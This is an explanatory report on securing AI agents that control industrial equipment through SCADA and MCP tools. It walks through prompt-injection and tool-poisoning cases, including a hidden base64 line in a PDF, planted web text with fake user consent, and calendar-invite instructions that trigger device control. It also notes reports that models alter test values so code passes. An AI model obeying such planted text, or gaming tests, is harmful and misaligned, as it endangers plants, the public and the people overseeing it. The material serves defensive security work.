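# Securing AI agents that control physical equipment against poisoned context and compromised tools

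## How language-model agents come to control physical equipment

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that repeatedly chooses a software tool, calls it and reads the result until the task is done. Automation companies and independent developers are now connecting these agents to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes such as water treatment, chemical production or building heating.

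An agent in an industrial plant may read manuals, alarm lists and sensor records, and some of its tools can start a motor or change a target pressure. Anyone who can alter what the agent reads, or who supplies one of its tools, may therefore be able to influence the equipment without breaking into the control network.

### The equipment and its layers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators such as valves, motors and heaters. It repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs the control program and updates its outputs. A setpoint is the target value the controller tries to hold, such as a tank level of two metres. An interlock is a condition in the control logic that blocks or forces an action regardless of what the operator commands. For example, an interlock can prevent a pump from starting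 while its inlet valve is shut.

Operators watch and command the process through supervisory control and data acquisition software (SCADA). The historian is the process-data archive, where engineers look up past measurements such as pressure. A safety instrumented system is separate from all of these and has its own sensors and logic. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit.

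Engineers conventionally arrange industrial networks in layers, following the Purdue model:

| Level | What sits there |
|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, valves, motors |
| 1 | PLCs and other controllers |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as the historian and production scheduling |
| 4 and 5 | Business systems, such as planning software and email |

Many plants put a buffer network between levels 3 and 4 so that office computers never connect to controllers directly. An LLM has no standard place in this scheme. In Siemens's published architecture, a gateway collects data from field equipment and passes it to WinCC OA, the company's SCADA product. Another program links WinCC OA to cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, so the model that chooses the command runs in a data centre outside the plant.

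### From a sentence to a moving pump

That linking program uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which agents discover and call tools. Anthropic, the AI company that developed MCP, reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that MCP's software kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month. That figure covers every kind of software, not only industrial uses.

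Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees; it holds the conversation, controls what the agent may connect to and enforces consent. One or more clients run inside the host, and each connects to exactly one server, which is a program that offers tools. By design, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or inspect another server. However, the host gathers what all the servers return into one place for the model to read, so their outputs are no longer separate there.

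ETM professional control, the Siemens company that develops WinCC OA, publishes an MCP server for it. *WinCC OA MCP Server* includes the sample request "Set the setpoint for pump P-101 to 50%". Carrying out that request in full would go roughly as follows.

1. Before the operator types anything, the client asks the server for its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of its parameters. The host places these in the context, which is all the text and data the model has before it when it chooses its next step.
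2. The operator types the sentence. The host adds it to the context and sends the whole to the model.
3. The model produces a tool call: the name of the tool that writes values, the variable for pump P-101, and the number 50. So far this is only text, and nothing in the plant has changed.
4. The client sends the call to the MCP server, which runs inside the SCADA system as one of its own processes and accepts requests that carry the right access token.
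5. The server writes the value, and the SCADA system passes the new setpoint down to the PLC.
6. On its next scan the PLC applies whatever interlocks and limits its engineers programmed, then changes the signal to the pump's motor. The pump speeds up or slows down.
7. Sensors measure the new flow, and the reading travels back up through the PLC to the SCADA system. The server returns a result, the host appends it to the context, and the model either calls another tool or reports to the operator.

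The result in the last step may confirm only that the server wrote the value. To learn what the pump did, the agent has to call a second tool and read the flow.

A person can step in between the third and fourth steps, but the protocol does not require it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. It adds that a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards is a recommendation. Whether the operator sees a confirmation box before the pump moves depends on who built the host and how the plant configured it. A server may also change its list of tools while in service, and the client then fetches the new definitions.

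The agent usually sets targets and leaves the fast work to the PLC. Tobey Strauch, a controls engineer writing in Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, says the hardware loop takes under 10 milliseconds and MCP adds a delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds. The model's own computing time adds further delay. Strauch also notes that the PLC can check incoming values before acting on them, and that safety processing can stay separate from machine control while still being able to stop the machine.

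In slower processes, the model can control the equipment directly. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) let an LLM set the power of two heaters on a laboratory rig to hold an average temperature while disturbances pushed the two sides to different temperatures. The LLM performed about as well as PID control, the standard feedback method in industry. A simulation tested each action the model proposed, a validator checked the result against limits, and rejected actions went back to the model with the reasons. When the researchers removed this correction loop, they found that it was critical to handling the rig's nonlinear behaviour. The experiment shows that an LLM can close a control loop without a conventional controller choosing the output, though a two-heater rig is far simpler than a refinery.

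### Why text can act as a command

The host joins the operator's sentence, the tool descriptions and the sensor readings into a single sequence of tokens, which are word fragments coded as numbers, and the model computes what should come next. Markers in the sequence show where the user's words and a tool's output begin. Developers train models to give the user's words more authority, but this learned tendency can fail. A PLC, by contrast, will not execute a number that arrives in a temperature register as program code.

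Each prompt that Vyas and Mercangöz used combined a directive setting out the agent's role and authority, plant facts inserted word for word, a required output format and a list of physical limits. All of it reached the model as text, so the model will probably respect a limit stated in the prompt, but an interlock in the PLC holds regardless of what the model has read.

Context poisoning means placing false data or hidden instructions in something an AI agent will read. False data alone can cause a harmful action. For example, an agent may open a valve because a sensor reading falsely shows that a tank is low.

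Indirect prompt injection is a form of context poisoning in which the model obeys instructions that its user never gave. For example, a contractor's maintenance note might contain an instruction for any AI assistant to raise a pump's setpoint. The injection succeeds if the agent summarising the note then raises the setpoint.

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions in a tool's name, description or parameter definitions, which the model reads before it calls any tool. The attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, because its description is already in the context when the model decides how to use the other tools.

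### What vendors ship in 2026

How much either attack could achieve depends on what the agent's tools can change, and on this point industrial products differ a good deal.

Some agents only read data and give advice. *TwinCAT 3 CoAgent for Operations*, from the German industrial-controller maker Beckhoff, monitors process values and log files, detects deviations and proposes step-by-step repairs to service staff. An attacker who misleads such an agent must still get a technician to act on the bad advice. In June 2026, Beckhoff's *Open, model-independent AI assistance for automation programming and controls engineering* (2026) described this product as upcoming. The version already announced for engineers writes control code and helps configure inputs and outputs, and an engineer approves each result before it takes effect.

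On April 28, 2026, CODESYS, which makes PC software for programming controllers from various manufacturers, released an MCP server for writing control code. According to CODESYS's *AI Meets IEC 61131-3*, a model can use the server to read a project, write or replace code in Structured Text (a text-based PLC language), run the compiler and correct its own errors. The server's tools work on the engineering project, and tools for monitoring and debugging a running controller are only planned, so the code has no physical effect until someone loads it onto a PLC.

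The engineer's review is therefore the main remaining barrier, but CODESYS writes that AI-generated changes regularly exceed what human review alone can validate. It also writes that models tend to alter the expected values in a test to make the test pass. Changes to the project, including deletions, take effect immediately, and the software offers limited means of undoing them. The company states that the system cannot yet run multi-step work without a person confirming each step, yet it describes the cycle of generating, checking and correcting code as automatic, with the engineer watching. How often a person confirms steps in practice probably depends on the host application.

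The WinCC OA server can change live values. ETM professional control warns that changes made through it directly affect the SCADA system and the connected processes, and advises testing in a safe environment first. Plant staff choose which tools are available by listing them in a settings file, and the sample file for a minimal setup includes the tool that writes values. To make an agent read-only, staff must remove all tools that can write values.

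The list of tools to exclude for read-only use seems to have grown. In a shorter and apparently earlier edition of the server's documentation, ETM professional control listed two. For version 1.3.1 it lists nineteen, including tools that change alarm settings, redefine the permitted range of a value and stop SCADA processes. The sample read-only configuration for that version includes a tool for connections over OPC UA, a common industrial data protocol, even though the same document lists that tool among those to exclude. A plant that copied the sample unchanged would have an agent that is not read-only by the vendor's own criteria.

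Independent developers have written similar servers for other Siemens SCADA products. *WinCC V8 MCP Server* (Vogler, 2025) provides tools that write one plant variable or a whole batch. Another open-source project, *WinCC Unified MCP XT*, can write variables and can acknowledge and reset the alarms that alert operators to problems.

Some tools let an agent manage a PLC without direct access to the process it controls. *wago-plc-mcp-server*, an open-source server for controllers made by the German company WAGO, gives access to the controller's management functions (network settings, remote login, reboots and firmware updates) but not to its control program or input and output values. An agent with these tools can still disturb the process, because a reboot normally interrupts the control program. The server's developer demonstrated it on 16 controllers at once and sees no architectural obstacle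 to running it on more than a hundred. According to the documentation, the assistant asks for confirmation before each write. The server keeps a tamper-evident log, but encryption is off by default on both of its connections.

One line in a settings file can determine whether a product can only read from equipment or can also write to it. Anyone assessing an installation needs the configured list of tools, because they can tell very little from the product's name.

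The number of plants that run agents with write access enabled is harder to establish, and the vendors' material gives no count. ABI Research, a market analysis firm, lists ABB, Siemens and the Chinese supplier SUPCON as supporting MCP and reports that customers are starting to move beyond pilot projects. *Industrial Agentic AI*, a research survey by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports, however, that industrial applications remain at an early stage and often follow predefined workflows, and that existing methods are still limited in process control. The two accounts could both be true if most of the agents being adopted advise people or write code, which are also the uses that the larger vendors' announcements mostly describe.

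Ren and colleagues separate software agents from embodied ones, such as robots, automated vehicles and intelligent machine tools. An LLM directs a robot through the same loop, but it commands movements instead of setpoints. Its context may also include camera images, so the model can read a printed sign in the robot's view along with its other text.

### Attackers who bring their own AI

Much of the recent news about AI and industrial security concerns a different danger, in which attackers use their own AI. In August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that people were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to probe Siemens controllers at American sites. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes the activity as reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. In October, the consultancy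 Booz Allen published the results of a test in an isolated laboratory. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026), written for SecurityWeek, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and went from a compromised perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

Attackers of that sort must first gain access to the plant's systems. The plant's own agent already has access, through a valid token and a connection that the plant's engineers set up, so an attacker who wants to misuse it needs only to supply malicious text or a compromised tool. The NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise blocking the controllers' communication port at the perimeter firewall. This stops an outsider's script from reaching a PLC over the internet, but it doesn't block a setpoint that the plant's own SCADA system sends at the agent's request.

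## Mapping what the agent reads, which tools it loads and what it can move

Securing an agent that controls plant equipment starts with finding out who can change the text it reads or the tools it uses, and what equipment they could then move. An ordinary inventory of machines and network connections won't show this, because it omits the emails the agent reads and the tool descriptions it loads.

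The map needs to list everything the agent reads and who can write to it, every tool it loads and who can change it, and every actuator those tools can reach and the worst physical result it could cause.

In an invented example, a water utility gives its operators an assistant for chlorine dosing. The assistant reads material from three outside sources: the chemical supplier's delivery emails, a maintenance contractor's notes and a laboratory's test results. It loads tools from two third-party servers, one for weather forecasts and one for a spare-parts catalogue. It also has two write tools on a server that the utility's own engineers wrote and maintain. One sets the chlorine dose and the other sets the speed of a high-pressure pump.

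*From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (2026) uses a similar plant, WaterWork, as a reference scenario, with high-pressure pumps, chlorine dosing and six Siemens PLCs. The paper lists 292 known software flaws across eight of the plant's assets and traces 15 multi-stage attack paths that depend on such flaws, but an attacker who misleads the dosing assistant may not need any of these flaws.

### Listing the sources

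People other than a source's owner can often write to it. The utility owns its mailbox, but the chemical supplier writes the delivery notes that arrive there, and so could anyone who took over the supplier's account. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises plants to manage who can view, access or modify their OT data. The advice mainly concerns data for training models, but it applies equally to what an agent reads while it works.

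Sources that contain only numbers also belong on the list, since false data can do harm without any hidden instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes this problem from an agent mistaking data for a command. In the example, a false laboratory result could lead the assistant to raise the dose.

Any tool that returns information is also a source. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that agent software typically puts tool outputs back into the context without marking how far the model should trust them. If a tool reads the historian, the map should name the tool's supplier and everyone who can write to the historian.

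### Listing the tools

For each tool, the map should record which server offers it, its version and who can change it. The US National Security Agency recommends such an inventory, including patch history, in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It also recommends regular network scans for unapproved MCP servers. The scans need repeating because a server may move to a different port.

A tool's name is not enough to identify it. The NSA describes programs that look up tools by name in public registries as well as local files, so an attacker can publish a tool under a familiar name and have it load in place of the real one. Past approval also doesn't reliably show what a server can do now, because a server that users have already accepted can often gain new capabilities without new approval.

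The record should also show whether each server checks who is calling. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) cites a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which 40.55% had no authentication. If the utility's server lacked authentication, anyone who could reach it over the network could change the chlorine dose without fooling the assistant.

Some tools may have come with the equipment. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now have built-in AI, and they advise buyers to make vendors disclose how they embed the AI and where the models run.

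### Listing what can move

The map should trace each write tool past the software variable it changes to the valve, pump or heater that responds. *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial control systems, distinguishes three kinds of PLC variable that an attacker might write to: reported measurements, commands to equipment, and settings such as setpoints and operating modes. The map should include all three, even reported measurements. Overwriting a reported tank level doesn't directly move equipment, but the PLC may respond to the false level by starting a pump.

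In the dosing example, the worst the dose tool could do is give customers water with a harmful amount of chlorine, or with too little to kill germs. The worst the pump tool could do might be to cause a pressure surge that bursts a main. These entries should assume that every protection has failed except those the agent cannot alter, such as a dose limit in the PLC.

RISK looks for conditions that the plant can no longer recover from by the time its detection system notices them. Whether an action can still be reversed at that point is worth its own column in the map, because staff can turn a pump back down but cannot recall water that has already reached people's taps.

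The RISK threat model assumes that an attacker cannot modify detection mechanisms or operator interfaces. That assumption may not hold for an agent, because some SCADA servers offer tools that change alarm settings or acknowledge alarms. An attacker who controlled such a tool could keep an attack unnoticed for longer, so alarm tools belong with the write tools even though they move no equipment.

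CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. If the map shows that the agent has a tool that can change a safety limit, the plant should remove the agent's access to that tool before analysing anything else.

### Where an attacker could stand

Chu separates attackers by position. External attackers have no access to the system but can place content where the agent will find it. Semi-trusted attackers have legitimate but limited access, and supply-chain attackers can compromise a model, tool or software framework upstream. For a plant, it helps to identify the people who could be in each position.

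**An outsider who sends mail** needs only the mailbox's address to write to the dosing assistant's context if the assistant reads every message. If it reads only the supplier's messages, the outsider has to forge one or break into the supplier's account.

**A supplier** writes documents that staff expect to be accurate, so a false concentration on a delivery note attracts less suspicion than a strange email. An attacker who has broken into the supplier's systems can send such a note without the supplier's knowledge.

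**A tool provider** can change tool descriptions, parameter descriptions and tool responses. In the threat model of *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, this attacker cannot change the developer's standing instructions to the model, the user's messages or the model itself.

**An insider** can write to shift logs, alarm texts and perhaps the agent's settings file. An engineer who is already allowed to change the dose from a SCADA screen gains little from the agent, except perhaps a way to hide who made the change. A clerk or technician who can edit a document but has no permission to operate the plant could gain that power through the agent, so the map should mark these people.

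Chu lists six classes of actor, from the developer to the environment, and argues that a defence is unsound if it assumes all of them are honest. A team can test its map against this list by checking that someone can identify which sources and tools each class of actor could alter.

### Counting the paths

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) defines two terms that help connect the lists. A source is a tool call whose output enters the context and may carry an attacker's data, and a sink is a tool call whose input can cause side effects. For a plant, it makes sense to count emails, documents and tool descriptions as sources too. A path then starts at anything an outsider can write and ends at any tool that can move equipment.

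When everything shares one context, each source that outsiders can write to and each third-party tool server has a path to every write tool. With S such sources, T third-party servers and W write tools, there are (S + T) × W paths. The dosing assistant has (3 + 2) × 2 = 10 paths.

The weather server belongs on the map even though it cannot write to anything, because the agent reads its tool descriptions in the same context as the write tools. *MCP-ITP* (2026) demonstrates attacks in which a poisoned description redirects an agent to other tools. The NSA describes how researchers connected a malicious server alongside a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose WhatsApp messages through the trusted server.

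The formula makes it easy to compare changes to the design:

| Change to the dosing assistant | Paths left |
|---|---|
| None | (3 + 2) × 2 = 10 |
| Disconnect the parts catalogue | (3 + 1) × 2 = 8 |
| Stop reading the contractor's notes | (2 + 2) × 2 = 8 |
| Remove the pump-speed tool | (3 + 2) × 1 = 5 |
| Remove the pump-speed tool and both third-party servers | (3 + 0) × 1 = 3 |
| Remove both write tools | (3 + 2) × 0 = 0 |

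Removing a write tool reduces exposure the most here, because the assistant has five outside inputs and only two write tools. If it had one outside input and a dozen write tools, removing the input would help more.

Removing both write tools leaves an assistant that can only advise. This is closer to the arrangement CISA and its partners describe as typical, in which LLMs work at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model, potentially on data exported from the OT network. The agencies encourage plants to push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems persistent access to the control network. Another option is to split the assistant so that the part that reads outside text cannot act.

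Some useful changes don't change the number of paths. A dose limit in the PLC makes the worst result less severe, but all ten paths remain. If the laboratory sends one number in a fixed field instead of a written report, the message can no longer carry a hidden instruction, though the number can still be false.

A path also doesn't prove that an attack would work. The benchmark that accompanies *Ghost in the Agent* contains 400 scenarios, and in half of them the attacker's content never reaches or influences the sink. In the other half it does, but the labels record only that influence, not whether the resulting action was unsafe. Counting paths shows where an attack is possible, but the plant's staff still have to decide which paths matter most.

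### Ranking the paths with SENTINEL

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-phase method called SENTINEL for choosing defences. The first two phases describe the system and rank the threats, and the other four choose, test and update the defences. The paper illustrates the method with a smart-grid case that did not use LLM agents.

Phase 1 describes the plant along four dimensions. The operational dimension covers timing, such as how quickly the plant must detect and respond to an attack and how much downtime it can accept. The resource dimension covers computing power, memory, bandwidth and energy. The trust dimension covers data sources, tools that cause physical action, links between agents, operator interfaces and outside services, so most of the information for it comes from the map. The criticality dimension covers injury, damage,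 interruption, data exposure and legal duties.

Some defences are too slow for the equipment they would protect. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a power grid protection relay with a 4-millisecond cycle. One method of detecting faked recordings checks for the trace that the mains frequency leaves in them, and it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. The relay would complete 3,750 to 5,000 cycles in that time, so the check cannot run inside its control loop, though it could still authenticate an operator's command. A change to a chlorine setpoint can probably wait 20 seconds too, so the water utility has more defences to choose from than the grid operator.

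Phase 2 sorts threats by the form of the attack, the attacker's capability and the surface where the attack arrives, which can be user–agent, agent–agent or agent–environment. The dosing assistant doesn't communicate with other agents, and its emails, notes, test results and third-party tools all fall under agent–environment. The designer then estimates each threat's likelihood, impact, difficulty of detection and cost of mitigation, and records the threat in a register as high, medium or low priority.

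Hatami and colleagues fill in a register for the agent–environment surface:

| | Indirect prompt injection | Sensor attack | Malicious tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Likelihood | High | Medium | High |
| Impact | High | Critical | High |
| Detection difficulty | High | High | High |
| Mitigation cost | Medium | High | Medium |

These ratings describe kinds of attack in general, so a plant has to replace them with its own, but the method has no scale that separates "high" from "critical" and no formula for combining the four estimates. The method gives high priority to threats with both high likelihood and severe impact, so it is unclear how to rank an unlikely attack that could poison a town. The categories also overlap. Malicious text in a document can count as prompt injection on the user–agent surface, where the impact is "severe", or as indirect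 prompt injection on the agent–environment surface, where it is "high".

Numerical threat scores can mislead when an agent controls physical equipment. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) adds up five scores for each threat. An advanced form of tool poisoning totals 21.5, or medium, partly because it is hard to discover and so gets a zero on one of the five. "Excessive agency", or giving an agent more power than it needs, is also rated medium, with its damage described as disclosure of information. That rating would badly understate the danger of an agent that controls chlorine.

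The map can at least reduce the number of judgements. In a shared context, the worst physical result depends on the write tool, not on where the malicious text came from. The utility can therefore rate impact once for each of its two write tools and likelihood once for each of its five outside inputs, for seven ratings instead of twenty. Engineers who know the process should rate impact, and security staff are better placed to rate likelihood.

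### What maps leave out

Memory is easy to forget because it looks like part of the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partners, lists it as a component alongside the model, tools, data sources and planning workflows. Memory needs its own entry because, according to *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), memory poisoning usually happens in two separate runs. The agent stores malicious data in one run, then retrieves it and causes harm in a later run.

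Chu adds that storing the content looks like a normal write and retrieving it looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. If the dosing assistant keeps notes between sessions, it has (3 + 2 + 1) × 2 = 12 paths. Disconnecting the supplier's mailbox would not remove what the assistant had already saved from it.

Logs can contain text written by outsiders, which is easy to overlook because people think of logs as machine output. Hatami and colleagues list them among the places where an agent can pick up hidden instructions. A login page, for example, may record whatever a stranger types as a user name, and an agent that later reviews failed logins will read it. Alarm text has a similar weakness, because the PLC sends the alarm but a person, who may work for a contractor, wrote the wording.

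A map that records only what each tool does when called leaves out the tool descriptions, so the weather server would look harmless. The map should contain the full text of every description and parameter definition, with the date it was copied, so that staff can compare it with what the server sends today. In the WhatsApp case, according to the NSA, the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use.

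## Tracing attacks that arrive in what the agent reads

Researchers have tested whether models act on text an attacker planted. Some traced a single attack from the planted text to the tool call, and others repeated attacks thousands of times to measure how often they succeeded.

### A salary letter that switched on a pump

In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (July 2025), the blogger veganmosfet tested the open-source MCP server for WinCC V8, using Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop and a simple mock-up of the SCADA system. In the scenario, an engineer uses one assistant for both the plant and office work such as email.

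1. The attacker emails the engineer a PDF. Anyone who opens it sees an ordinary request for a salary review.
2. The PDF also contains a line in small white type on a white background. A person cannot see it, but the line reaches the model's context with the rest of the text.
3. The attacker has written the line in base64, a common way of coding data as letters and digits. It looks like gibberish to a person or a simple keyword filter, but the model can decode it.
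4. The engineer asks the assistant to summarise the document.
5. The model writes a normal summary. It also calls the tool that writes SCADA values and sets the pump's variable to "true", because the decoded line told it to.
6. The host would normally ask the engineer to confirm the call. The engineer, tired of confirmation boxes, had earlier clicked "always accept" for this kind of request, so the call goes through.

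veganmosfet found no bug in the MCP server, and every component did what its developers had built it to do. The attack needed the PDF's text and the write tool to share one context, and it needed the engineer's standing approval. The engineer's request had nothing to do with the plant, so even a crude comparison between the request and the tool call would have shown that something was wrong.

The blogger's mock-up only recorded a changed value. The part of the story where the pump starts in the wrong phase of production and damages several machines is fiction. The blogger also knew the name of the pump's variable from building the mock-up. A real attacker would have to learn that name, or get the agent to look it up with a tool that lists the plant's variables.

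### The same trick on six models

In November 2025 veganmosfet published a follow-up, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, which compared six models. For it, veganmosfet wrote a small agent that could fetch web pages and connected it to a mock SCADA server. The planted text, in transparent letters on a web page, was again meant to make the agent switch on a pump.

This agent never asked anyone for permission, so only the model's own judgement could have stopped it. All six models switched on the pump, even though the agent's standing instructions were to prefer read-only commands unless explicitly asked, and the write tool's description included a warning that the tool controls real industrial equipment.

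Four of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and had between 4 billion and 230 billion parameters. The same planted text worked on all four. It reported a fake system error, followed by a fake exchange in which the user agreed to the repair. GPT-4o needed a different text, which presented the task as a game. GPT-5 took the most effort because it tended to refuse to write values without explicit permission. The attack that succeeded used a puzzle, a claim that the equipment was only a demonstration, and an unusual word in place of "set".

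veganmosfet published one successful text for each model and no count of failed attempts. The tests therefore prove that each model can fail, but they give no failure rate.

The author also printed the exact text the smallest model received. In that model's format, a tool's output follows the same marker that opens the user's turn, and only an inner tag identifies it as a tool result. This may help explain why a fake user reply was so effective, since it appeared where the user's real words normally go.

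### A calendar title that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants, which people were already using, and operated real devices through them. They used only their own accounts and homes.

In Gemini, an orchestrator agent plans the task and calls specialised agents, such as one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home, which controls household devices. Google lets only the orchestrator start other agents and keeps each agent's context private, but the orchestrator reads whatever each agent returns.

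The attacker, who needs only the victim's email address, sends a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, the meeting may appear in the calendar automatically. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings, the Calendar agent returns the titles, and the instructions enter the orchestrator's context. The title includes invented markers suggesting that the list of events has ended and new instructions have begun.

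The title contains an instruction for Gemini to wait until the user types a word such as "thanks" or "great" before acting. When the user does, the orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, which opens the windows or turns on the boiler.

The delay bypasses the limit on agents starting each other because the orchestrator makes the call in reply to a message from the user. It would also defeat a safeguard that checked for suspicious tool calls only in the step right after the agent read outside text. A control-room operator could set off the same sequence by asking for the shift notes and then thanking the assistant.

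Nassi and colleagues rated the danger with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored likelihood on six factors from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. By their description, the attack scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge of the victim, 3 for preparation time and 2 for the user's part in it:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

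Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". For impact, they took the worst of four ratings.

| | Opening the windows | Turning on the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Severe | Moderate |
| Privacy | Critical | Negligible |
| Daily operations | Minor | Minor |
| Money | Negligible | Minor |
| Overall risk | Critical | High |

The windows' overall rating comes from the privacy risk, because someone could photograph the resident through them. The risk of a burglar climbing in was rated only "severe". These ratings suit a flat, but a plant that uses a steam boiler for process heat would need to rate the same action again.

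The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, including deleting calendar events and streaming video of the user. They report that 73% pose a high to critical risk, although only ten of the 14 on their list, or 71%, are rated in that range.

They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google called the techniques "theoretical" but sped up work on its defences. It added confirmations for sensitive actions, including device control, along with stricter handling of web links and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations to confirm that the defences worked, but gave no success rates.

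Nassi and colleagues estimate that a suitable set of defences would lower the risk from critical to medium for the windows and from high to low for the boiler. They rescored the likelihood of an attack, assuming that the attacker would then need AI expertise, costly computers and months of preparation. They did not test these estimates by attacking a defended system.

### Between a written value and a physical effect

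A mock-up has no control logic to counteract a changed value, but a running plant does. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether LLM agents can turn access to a PLC into lasting physical effects, lists three reasons a valid write can fail to have such an effect: the variable may be irrelevant to the process, the control logic may overwrite it, or the change may not be enough to sustain a physical condition.

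The pump in veganmosfet's scenario could fail in the second way. In automatic mode, the PLC may decide on each scan whether the pump should run and overwrite the attacker's value within a fraction of a second. An interlock could also keep the pump off.

A changed setpoint is more likely to last than a command to switch a pump on or off, because the PLC will work towards an attacker's setpoint just as it would an operator's, within the limits its engineers programmed. A mock-up that switches a pump on and off may therefore exaggerate the effect of direct commands and provide little evidence about setpoint changes, which are more serious.

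A mock-up also cannot show whether anyone would notice an attack. Operators hear a large pump start and may get an alarm, but they could easily miss a chlorine dose that rises by a few per cent each day.

### Planted text in industrial documents

Much of what a plant's agent reads is paperwork. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) gave five models six kinds of industrial document task: converting product datasheets to a standard digital format, classifying chemical hazards, writing maintenance work orders, extracting data from suppliers' quotes, writing quality-control reports and classifying goods for customs. Some of the real documents are not public, so they created artificial ones.

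Of 3,000 trials with planted text, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. The success rate depended heavily on the attacker's goal.

| Aim of the planted text | Success rate across the six tasks | Success rate with Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Replace true information with false | 74–97% | 45% |
| Leave out required information | 27–78% | 5% |
| Break the required format | 61–71% | 1% |
| Leak information | 61–71% | 2% |
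| Ignore part of the task and do something else | 36–58% | 0% |

The choice of model mattered even more. Three small open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, failed in 84% to 90% of trials. GPT-4o failed in 55.8% and Claude Sonnet in 10.7%. (The paper gives the Claude model's version as 4.6 in one place and 5 in another.) The small models raise the overall failure rate to 65.1%, while the other two average about 33%, so a plant should not take the overall rate as an estimate of its own risk.

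The researchers placed half of the attacks inside the document, where the rate was 57.0%, and added the other half to the end of the prompt, where it was 73.2%. An outsider who can only send a document is limited to the lower rate, because adding text to the prompt requires access to the software that assembles it.

The task closest to plant operation was writing maintenance work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Planted falsehoods reached the finished work order in 97% of trials, while attempts to make the models leave something out succeeded in only 27%. A false work order could send a technician to the wrong machine or delay a needed repair. However, a person would probably read it first, and no model in the study could operate equipment.

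Watson and colleagues scored the outputs by searching for telltale words and did not check whether the rest of each document was correct. Some cases were hard to classify as successes or failures. In one, Claude Sonnet reported that a supplier's document contained an attempt to change the price to one cent, and used the real quote of $11,040. In another, it warned that a confidential reference number looked out of place, but leaked the number by repeating it in the warning.

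### Blunt orders and plausible claims

The best-known form of prompt injection tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. Developers now train models to resist it, and in several recent experiments it was much less effective than injected text that sounds like part of normal work.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) studied assistants that review security logs. Intruders can plant text in these logs through the user names they try or the web addresses they request. The researchers created artificial log entries, planted text in the malicious ones and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested all 48 combinations of four attack styles, three tasks and four levels of defence, with 120 malicious entries in each.

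When the model had to label each log entry, attackers never got a malicious entry labelled as harmless by directly ordering the model to ignore its instructions. Falsely claiming to speak for a security administrator worked 68% of the time when the assistant had no defences. Telling the model that log fields are untrusted data, and marking where each field begins and ends, reduced this to 15%.

Summaries were easier to corrupt. The most effective text imitated the log's structure, with a false end marker followed by a false verdict. Without defences, it distorted 96% of the summaries. The distorted summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, but none used the explicit label "benign". A plant that checked its assistant's alarm summaries only for wrong labels would miss these distortions.

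Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in the undefended labelling task, but none succeeded against the real model. This is evidence that older results can mislead, although it comes from one model and artificial logs. The model had no tools, so the study shows how planted text can distort advice but not how it can cause an action.

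*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) gave models mock tools in a computer network management setting. This work resembles plant operation in that staff need approval to change a configuration, and a wrong change can do immediate damage. In each scenario, the model received an operator's task and a document such as a ticket, alert or log extract, then chose a single tool call.

The benchmark has 40 scenarios with blunt attacks, which tell the model to ignore policy or skip approval. Another 40 have plausible attacks, such as a forged approval from a manager or an urgent notice from a vendor. The researchers ran all of them on three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first without protection and then with six defences. The table gives the share of trials that ended in an unsafe tool action.

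| Defence | Blunt attacks | Plausible attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5% | 37.8% |
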